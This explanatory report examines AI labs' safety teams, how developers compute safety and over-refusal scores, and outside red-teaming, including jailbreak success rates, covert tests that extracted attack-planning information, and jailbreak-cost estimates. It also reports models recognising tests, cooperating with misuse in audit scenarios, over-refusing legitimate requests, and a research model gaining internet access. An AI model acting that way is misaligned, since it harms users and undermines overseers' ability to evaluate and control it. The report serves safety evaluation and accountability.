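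xAI's framework, dated August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to deal with identified risks but does not define who decides on deployment. It also allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified. That may be reasonable in some cases, but without a named decision-maker nobody outside knows who would weigh the two.

The index goes further on xAI and reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI does not appear to have replied publicly to this finding. The institute relied on public material and survey answers, and xAI had not filled in the survey. Someone at the company did carry out the tests of weapons knowledge, cyberattack and loss of control in the Grok 4.20 card of April 2026, but that could have been a dedicated team, engineers with other duties or contractors. The finding is therefore a strong criticism of xAI's disclosure but weaker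 evidence about its staffing.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. A ruling in his favor would show how the company treated one employee, but not whether it had a safety team.

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published safety frameworks, where decision rights might be described. The three Chinese companies have each signed industry commitments to appoint a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. Mistral has signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which include defining roles and providing sufficient resources.

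### Teams that companies closed or moved

Even a team with a clear name and remit may be disbanded before the next safety report. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to its generative AI product group and others to its AI infrastructure group. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

Four months earlier, OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and distributed its work among other research groups, describing this as closer integration. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than new products and that the team had struggled to get computing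 power.

OpenAI also closed the team that advised on its readiness for AGI in October 2024. In September 2025 it moved the small group that shaped its models' behaviour, including their tendency to flatter users, into a larger training team. It disbanded a mission alignment team in February 2026 and reassigned its members. That same month, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit.

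OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 affected the people named in the survey. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke as interim head of safety systems. According to Stan, the reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

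In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, repeated the report without independently confirming it. OpenAI denied the report, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added this response a day after first publishing the story. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

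In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for biology and for cyberattack. The accounts differ on whether a single Preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued in the original story that no single team now had the whole picture, although nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing who leads the team, how many people are on it and what they do.

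Companies usually explain such changes by saying they have spread the work across other groups. This can work well. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may catch a problem months before a separate team would see the finished version, and product groups may take advice more readily from a colleague than from an outside reviewer.

The drawbacks are harder for outsiders to see. A specialist who joins a product group gets a manager whose main job may be to ship the product. Commitments attached to the old team can also lapse without anyone formally cancelling them. After Superalignment was disbanded, outsiders could no longer ask what share of computing power the team was getting. A risk that involves two subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape its developer's control, may also need a group that looks at both.

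OpenAI continued to assess severe risks and act on them after the reported end of its Preparedness team. About a month later, it designated Astra as Critical for cyberattack, and Astra's card still had a long section on severe risks. In September 2026, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. Neither event shows whether the assessments were better or worse than before the reorganisation.

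David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026, wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism is mainly about culture and pace, which a list of teams or a chart of decision rights wouldn't show.

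Safety staff also need to be able to disagree without losing their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, including a co-leader of its programme on safety cases, the structured arguments it had called for in September. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SAG and the board's safety committee, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within the company's working norms and denied being the source of a leak to a news site. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. The letter is their side of a dispute and can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the safety teams could become less useful as a check even if the organisation chart stayed the same.

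### What makes a claim about a team checkable

Six facts would let an outsider test a developer's claim that it has a team for a risk. None of the five companies that completed the survey has supplied all six. Developers also need to give these facts for each harm, because a company can have a well-documented team for biological weapons and disclose almost nothing about who handles child safety.

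- The team needs a name that stays the same between reports or, if it changes, a note saying what replaced it. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a renamed team from a closed one.
- Its remit should list the harms it covers and say whether it measures them, reduces them or both. "Safety" alone could mean anything from research on future models to closing fraudsters' accounts.
- A staff figure should count full-time people once each, as the institute asked, and leave out those who only help occasionally. For research teams, computing power matters as well, as the dispute over Superalignment showed.
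- The reporting line should run up to a named executive, with a statement of whether that person is also responsible for building or selling models. At OpenAI, Glaese's title since July covers both research and safety.
- The developer should state whether the team can delay a release, who can overrule it, and how often each has happened. A formal power that nobody has ever used may mean that every launch was safe, or that using it would be bad for a career.
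- Published work provides some evidence that a team is active. Anthropic's alignment and frontier red teams have their own websites, and OpenAI started a blog for alignment research in December 2025. Trust and safety teams have fewer research papers to show, but they can publish figures on enforcement or accounts of the abuse they have stopped, as OpenAI does in its regular reports on malicious use.

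## How developers score their own models on harmful requests

When a safety report gives a percentage for a usage-policy harm, the developer has usually written the test, chosen which version of the model to test and arranged the grading. Each choice can change the result by several points, so two similar scores may measure different things.

### How a score is made

The developer starts by collecting requests. OpenAI draws many of its test cases from real conversations, and Anthropic organises its own by policy area and language. A fixed list of messages doesn't work for testing longer conversations, because each message has to respond to the model's last answer. Instead, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages.

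Next, the developer decides which snapshot of the model to test, whether to include the system prompt and filters, and how long the model may reason before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to Astra's predecessor, reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and capability tests at the highest, which better shows the most the model can do. For Astra's card, OpenAI ran most harmful-request tests without the product's safeguards, but turned on the protections for under-18s when it tested how the model treats teenagers.

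The model then answers every request, sometimes more than once because its answers vary. A grader, which may be a person but is often another language model, checks each answer against written rules. The developer then works out the share of acceptable answers in each category. Three measures are common:

- Violation rate = disallowed answers ÷ harmful requests tested
- Safe completion rate = answers and actions within policy ÷ harmful requests tested
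- Over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

Suppose a model gets 500 harmful requests and stays within policy on 480. Its safe completion rate is 96% and its violation rate is 4%. If it also refuses 6 of 200 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 3%. Anthropic's "harmless response rate" is close to a safe completion rate, since it is the share of answers that did not further the requested harm.

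A model that refused every request would have a perfect safe completion rate but be useless, so readers also need the over-refusal rate. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap relative of Astra, did well on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but OpenAI noted that some of its higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

In long conversations, the score also depends on whether the developer counts messages or whole conversations. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A model that gave one bad answer out of ten in every conversation would score 90% by OpenAI's method and 0% by Anthropic's.

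### GPT-6 Astra and the Production Benchmarks

OpenAI introduced its main set of harmful requests, the Production Benchmarks, after its models began to score close to the maximum on an older standard set. The company chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a model mishandles one in ten such requests in daily use. OpenAI tests the model without the product's safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour meets the company's "safety bar", but it doesn't give a number for that bar.

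According to OpenAI, Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published at launch, calls the change a Pareto improvement, meaning Astra handles harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. The overall result doesn't hold in every field. In biology, for example, needless refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

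The card's results for violence and cyberattack show how much the choice of requests matters:

| Test (share of safe responses) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak prompts, moderate violence | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts, severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts, cyberattack | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Cyber safety, production chat | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Cyber safety, synthetic agent tasks | 99.8% | 99.2% |
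| Cyber safety, partly synthetic agent tasks | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Astra scores far higher than older models on the jailbreak prompts, partly because automated attackers wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores don't represent their behavior in ordinary traffic. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the production chat test, where 3.0% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 1.7% for Sol. The table of cyber safety scores has no margins of error, so the difference may be noise.

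The Production Benchmarks have a milder version of the same bias. If a company picks requests because an old model failed them, a new model with different weaknesses will tend to look better even if it is no safer overall. Still, some newer OpenAI models have scored lower than older ones in several categories.

### Why an old card and a new card don't match

OpenAI tested a model called GPT-5.5 Instant for two cards published three months apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the results from May, and the August card gives another set for the same model name:

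| Category (share of safe responses) | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card | GPT-5.6 Sol, August card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 93.4% | 91.3% | 95.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 95.7% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 82.7% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 87.8% | 84.4% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 70.3% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
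| Sexual content | 80.6% | 83.6% | 91.4% |

The August card gives hate scores for both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly lower. Comparing its August score with the May card's score for GPT-5.5 Instant would instead show an improvement of more than 15 points. OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models. A looser policy could raise a score even if the model's answers stayed the same.

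Category names can also mislead. In May OpenAI merged its harassment test into its hate test, and renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing that category's test. The new name matters because the category covers graphic content, while requests for help with real violence belong under violent illicit behaviour.

Even within one table, small differences may mean little. The August card doesn't give the number of conversations in each category, but all its hate scores are consistent with a set of 57 conversations and all its extremism scores with a set of 53. If the sets are that small, one bad answer lowers a score by nearly two points, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on extremism because of a single conversation.

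For the May card, OpenAI tested whether score changes were statistically significant, using only the requests on which two models got different grades. GPT-5.5 Instant scored significantly lower than the previous model on gore (down from 86.7% to 70.3%) and sexual content (85.7% to 80.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower in both categories than the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI still released both models, saying that a separate safeguard would keep graphic erotic content from reaching users and that additional protections would limit what under-18s could see.

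The August card also reports that, in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable answers. The simulation may have been unrealistically hard, or the trial may have missed rare but serious conversations. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy after launch.

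### Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1

In this part of its card, Anthropic uses "Mythos 5.1" for the model on the API without a system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" for the model with the claude.ai prompt. The single-turn tests, in which the model answers one message, gave these results:

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
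| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |

Without the system prompt, the new model was the worst of the five at handling harmful requests. Its failure rate was 5.33%, nearly twice Mythos 5's 2.91%. The difference is larger than the margins of error (0.73 points for the new model and 0.20 for Mythos 5).

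Most of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, and less came from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. The model typically refused the explicit request, then added practical detail presented as harm reduction. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's strict grading counts many such answers as failures. Health workers sometimes give drug users similar advice, so part of the decline may reflect a disagreement about what a good answer is. The decline would still matter to a company that wanted its chatbot to avoid discussing illegal drugs.

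The decline disappears on claude.ai, where the system prompt cuts the new model's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, about as low as Fable 5's. Opus 5 does better than the new model on the API but worse on claude.ai. Software companies that use the API write their own instructions for the model, so their customers don't automatically get the benefit of Anthropic's system prompt. These percentages don't reflect the other safeguards that Anthropic applies to API traffic.

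The improvement comes with a small increase in over-refusals. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, the claude.ai prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 340 needless refusals, at Anthropic's measured rates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Most people would accept the extra refusals to prevent help with a murder, but perhaps not to prevent a slightly too detailed answer about drugs.

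In longer conversations without the system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on tracking and surveillance, violent extremism and biological weapons. The system prompt improved results across the risk areas, especially for suicide and self-harm, child safety and biological weapons. Anthropic grades each risk area by different rules, so a higher score in one area doesn't mean the model handles it better than another.

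Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found weaknesses that a percentage can't show. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. On the most clearly harmful requests, it was as firm as its predecessor.

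### How a score can mislead

A saturated test can hide differences between models, so OpenAI moved to the harder Production Benchmarks, although this means its newer results can't be compared with those in older cards. Anthropic's API test for over-refusal now seems to be saturated too. Mythos 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests and Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Harder harmless requests would show whether the models have stopped over-refusing in general or only on these prompts.

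A model can also do well because the test resembles its training. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, then used one it had held out of training to write half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test. OpenAI's table combines the results for the two halves, but even if every failure came from the held-out attacker's prompts, Astra would have resisted 83% of them in the cyber test and 96.6% in the severe violence test. Astra therefore learned more than how to resist the attackers it trained against, though another attacker might use methods that OpenAI's attackers did not.

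Grader errors matter more as models improve. Suppose five of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. About ten of the roughly 15 reported failures will be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its tests with repeated attacks, where the model has to answer safely and the grader has to judge correctly every time. Checking samples by hand can help, as Anthropic's transcript reviews do for its conversation tests. For a separate test of gender stereotypes, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the grader and reported that its ratings were consistent with human ratings. Similar evidence for each category of harmful request would make the safety scores easier to trust.

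Mistakes can also happen before grading starts. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. Readers can see the revision and the reason for it in the change log.

A score may describe a version of a model that users no longer get. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to a newer model in ChatGPT than in OpenAI's coding and work products, so OpenAI added the month to each name in its card. OpenAI has since listed an October update to two of the GPT-6 models. Anthropic ran its harmlessness tests on the final snapshot of its model, but used a "near-final" version of the claude.ai system prompt. That prompt accounts for nearly five points on the single-turn test, so a late edit to its wording could change the score.

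A combined score can hide a weakness in one area. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 overall, and Anthropic attributed more than half of that gap to illegal substances. If all 16 policy areas had equal weight, Mythos 5.1 would have scored at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 in that area. Similarly, an average across seven languages could make a weakness in Hindi or Korean hard to see.

Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI looked for signs of this in a simulation of its staff's coding work, by checking whether the models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test. Astra's did in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original work. These were coding tasks, so the rate on harmful requests could differ. The Production Benchmarks should be harder to recognise as tests because they are based on real conversations.

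OpenAI also checked whether this awareness explained why GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, and about 37% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which any of three models had mentioned a test. Openly expressed awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but the check can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing it down. That possibility is harder to dismiss for Astra, which is much better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what to write in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

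## How outside red-teaming tests a safety claim

An external evaluator can check a developer's claim with its own requests and graders. The conclusions it can draw depend heavily on how much access it gets and how many attempts it makes.

### Who does the testing

Developers hire individual experts, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and also firms and non-profits that specialise in one kind of danger. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI named Irregular for cyberattacks, SecureBio for biology and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour by the model. Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of GPT-5.5 and the final launch candidates.

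Government institutes get similar early access and sometimes more. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' written reasoning. Testers with this information can go straight to the likely weak points, while ordinary attackers have to guess. A safeguard that survives has therefore passed a hard test, but one that fails may still be hard to break for attackers without this information.

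A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a certain kind of weakness. OpenAI has one, and Meta's bounties extend to catastrophic risks. Bounty hunters usually attack the released product with its filters on, and they earn nothing for a failed attempt. Bounties are useful for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how common they are, because people who report a successful attack rarely say how many attempts failed first.

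Academics mostly test models after release and decide for themselves what to publish. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven American and Chinese models with one protocol covering text, image understanding, image generation and 18 languages. Academics can compare companies that would never share a test with each other, but they usually can't switch off a company's filters to test the model without them.

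Journalists, consumer groups and public auditors use the product as a customer would. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok through its mobile app, its website and its account on X. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in January. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first, but the testers later obtained information that the office judged viable for planning attacks, according to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). Companies can't prepare for covert tests, so these tests come closest to what a real attacker would meet.

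### What the companies told the survey

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had commissioned independent tests before releasing their most capable public model. Z.ai said it had not. Meta named eight organisations. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, for cyberattack testing, and referred the Future of Life Institute to its system cards for the rest. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, so outside tests would cover only part of what its cards report.

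The survey defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company, which is stricter than normal practice. Of its testers, OpenAI listed only METR and the British and American government institutes as free of financial ties. Its list of testers without governance ties also includes Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Gray Swan and FAR.AI are on neither list. OpenAI also gives testers free credits to use its models, which it doesn't consider a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. Skilled testing is expensive and somebody has to pay for it, but a testing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if its current contract is fair.

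Two companies gave at least one tester a helpful-only model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field, but the testers still used a model trained to refuse. Two companies also reported that the longest continuous access they had given lasted between two and three weeks.

All three companies that answered a question about query limits said they had allowed testers more queries than paying customers, but had still capped the number. Google DeepMind added that it adjusts the cap to the tester's needs and to what is technically feasible. Because a cap limits the number of attempts, a test that finds no problems proves less than it would without one.

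A developer that logs testers' prompts can fix the weaknesses they found, but it can also learn what to expect in the next test, so testers may hold back their best questions. Google DeepMind said it does not log testers' exchanges with its models, although testers share some of them by agreement. Another company offered to keep no data on request, where technically possible.

OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run on a released model. Results from before the release are under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators need approval to publish them. METR has published after such a review and said it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind has the final say on its own cards, where it publishes high-level summaries of what testers found. Some findings by the government institutes never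 become public, which OpenAI says is what those evaluators prefer.

Outsiders had even less information a few years ago. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that nobody else could corroborate the tests that METR, Apollo Research and others had run for Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute had published results for five models without naming the models. OpenAI's cards now name the testers and report some of their findings, but readers still can't repeat the tests.

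OpenAI also said in its survey response that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. This timing matters little for fraud or sexual content but much more for cyberattack and loss of control, because a model that can break into systems endangers the company's own network from the first day staff use it. OpenAI has since introduced a review that models must pass before staff can use them.

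### What a run of clean attempts proves

Suppose a model fails on each attempt with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so one result reveals nothing about the next. The chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester sees no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

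(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a tester makes n independent attempts and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts with no failures, the true failure rate could still be close to 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such attempts, which a low query cap may not allow.

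An attacker needs only one success. The chance of at least one in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which grows quickly:

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A model that handles 99% of harmful requests properly is nearly safe when a user makes one bad request on impulse, but it would probably fail at some point if someone spent an afternoon trying. Developers who publish only a per-request rate leave readers to work out this difference.

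### Why real attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume independence, which real attacks lack, and the error can go in either direction.

Failures tend to cluster. If a model always answers one of 200 harmful requests and always refuses the other 199, its average failure rate is 0.5%. Someone who picks one of these requests at random and repeats it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of success, not the 63% they would have if every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, while someone who tries each request once is certain to succeed. The published rate doesn't show this difference, so it helps to know whether a developer's failures are scattered or concentrated in a few topics.

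An attacker's chance of success also rises over a session instead of staying constant, because the attacker can build on partial answers and a jailbreak that works on one request often works on others. But a company that monitors accounts may close one after a run of suspicious requests, and the formula leaves that out too.

The average success rate in red-teaming is a poor guide to what a determined person can achieve, because success can be very uneven. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions, includes a set of results from its Arena in which 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. That is an average of about 1,260 attempts per person. If everyone had made that many, and each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have broken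 a model at least once. Only 1,179 people (26%) did, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others presumably gave up after a few tries, so the figures don't measure skill alone.

The number of attempts can also overstate the evidence when none succeed. If 300 failed attempts consist of 30 basic ideas with ten small variations on each, the tester may have only about 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the success rate is nearly 10% instead of 1%. Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but that doesn't justify an upper bound of 3/6,500. Developing one jailbreak can take hundreds of requests, so the firm may have made only a few dozen serious attempts.

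### The 0.00 in the Grok 4.20 card

xAI's April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 has some of the lowest violation rates in any safety report. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI tested both. The earlier figures below, for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Test (share of harmful requests answered) | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20, single agent | Grok 4.20, multi-agent |
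| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct requests | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jailbreak in the user's message | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful tasks for an agent (AgentHarm) | 0.14 | 0.30 | — |

xAI used its own set of several thousand requests in six languages and had another model grade the answers. It rounds to two decimal places, so 0.00 covers every rate below 0.5%. If the set had 3,000 requests, Grok could have given 14 disallowed answers and still scored 0.00. At a rate just under 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If Grok had really given no disallowed answers to 3,000 requests, the upper bound would be about 0.1%, and the chance over 200 attempts would be no more than 18%. Printing the number of violations beside the rate would tell readers which is closer to the truth.

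With jailbreaks in the user's message, the card's rates are 0.01 and 0.02. If these rates are accurate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have an 87% or 98% chance, respectively, of succeeding at least once. xAI's conclusion that Grok 4.20 "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode" is fair on average, but it is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would get.

Other results in the card are much worse. On AgentHarm, a public test that gives the model explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment, the single-agent version of Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 30%, about twice that of Grok 4.1. xAI also ran an automated audit in which an AI tool built detailed scenarios to draw out misbehaviour. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, 18% of the agent scenarios and 32% of those in which the system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI attributes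 this vulnerability to Grok's improved ability to follow system prompts. These results don't contradict the 0.00, because the tests put the model in different situations, but they show that the 0.00 alone is misleading about the model as a whole.

To contradict the card's violation rate of 0.00, an outside tester would have to test the released version of Grok 4.20, without the product's filters, on single, direct requests that break xAI's policy. If the true rate is below 0.5%, five or more violations in 300 such requests would occur less than 2% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the card's figure if the requests resembled xAI's own. xAI keeps its requests private, so it could reply that the outsider's were harder or that its policy allows some of them. If xAI published a sample, outsiders could judge that reply more easily.

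Outside evaluations of Grok mostly measure different things from xAI's own tests. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives Grok 4.20 itself a preliminary score of 71, eleventh of 17 models, but a combined safety score can't be compared with a violation rate. Common Sense Media reviewed the whole product, including its age checks and content moderation, about eleven weeks before xAI published the card. An outside finding that Grok often helps with harmful agent tasks would be consistent with xAI's own account.

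Long conversations are a more serious gap, because all of xAI's chat refusal tests consist of single messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared how often attacks succeeded in one message and over several. The two rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and the direction of the difference varied across models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that models need protection, but its conclusion that one rate can't substitute for the other is hard to dispute. A high failure rate for Grok 4.20 in long conversations would not contradict the 0.00, but it would show that xAI had not tested enough.

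xAI's outside testers might have filled some of these gaps. The company gave them an early version of the model to test its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and had outsiders check separately for deception and scheming. It did not name the testers or report what they found.

Grok 4.20 is no longer xAI's latest model. The company published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) in July and has since released a card for Grok 4.6. The April figures don't apply to either newer model.

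### When an outside result refutes a claim

An outside result can refute a developer's claim only if both concern the same version of the model, which can be hard to establish. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and had not mentioned them in the card. Companies also update models without renaming them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers should record the date and the most precise version name available. A developer that wants to dismiss a result as out of date should state what it changed.

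The tester has to examine the layer that the safety claim covers, since breaking a bare model doesn't refute a claim about a product with filters. Fallback models make this harder, because someone who tests Fable 5.1's cyber abilities may be grading answers from Claude Opus 4.8. By contrast, xAI promises in its card for Grok 4.6 never to silently switch to another model.

People who agree on version and layer can still disagree about what counts as harmful. Anthropic grades strictly and counts some harm-reduction advice on drugs as a failure, but another grader could pass the same answer. The term "universal jailbreak" also has no fixed meaning. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses it for an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, but a stricter tester might require nearly all.

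The outside test should also involve attacker effort comparable to that in the developer's own test. If a developer claims that its safeguard held for 74 hours, a break after 1,000 hours doesn't make the claim false, though it matters to anyone relying on the safeguard. If the developer had claimed that no universal jailbreak exists, any such jailbreak would refute that claim, however much effort it took. Developers therefore rarely make the stronger claim. The Government Accountability Office's four covert tests would refute a claim that these chatbots never help plan an attack, but four tests can't show how often they do.

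Many safety claims are too vague for outside red-teaming to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and worries that talk of outside auditing is premature. Cotra was writing about loss of control, where researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. Refusal rates are easier to check because they are numbers, but the developer still has to state which model version, layer and policy a rate applies to, and report it to enough decimal places.

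A finding that doesn't refute a developer's safety claim can be more useful than one that does. For example, a parent deciding whether a teenager should use Grok would learn more from a review of the app than from a precise replication of xAI's refusal test.

### Comparing developers on the same test

Since developers write their own tests, only an outsider can run the same test on several companies' models. Few outsiders did so in the early years. Kaiyom and colleagues cited a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They responded by running a set of five benchmarks on 24 models.

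*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measures safeguards by estimating what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5.

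A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because it shows roughly who could afford the attack, but the price depends on the tools used. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and warns that surviving the test doesn't make a model secure. All four developers have since released newer models.

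Two comparisons from December 2026 cover many more models. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December, covers 56. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used. Each model gets harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. Its score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first.

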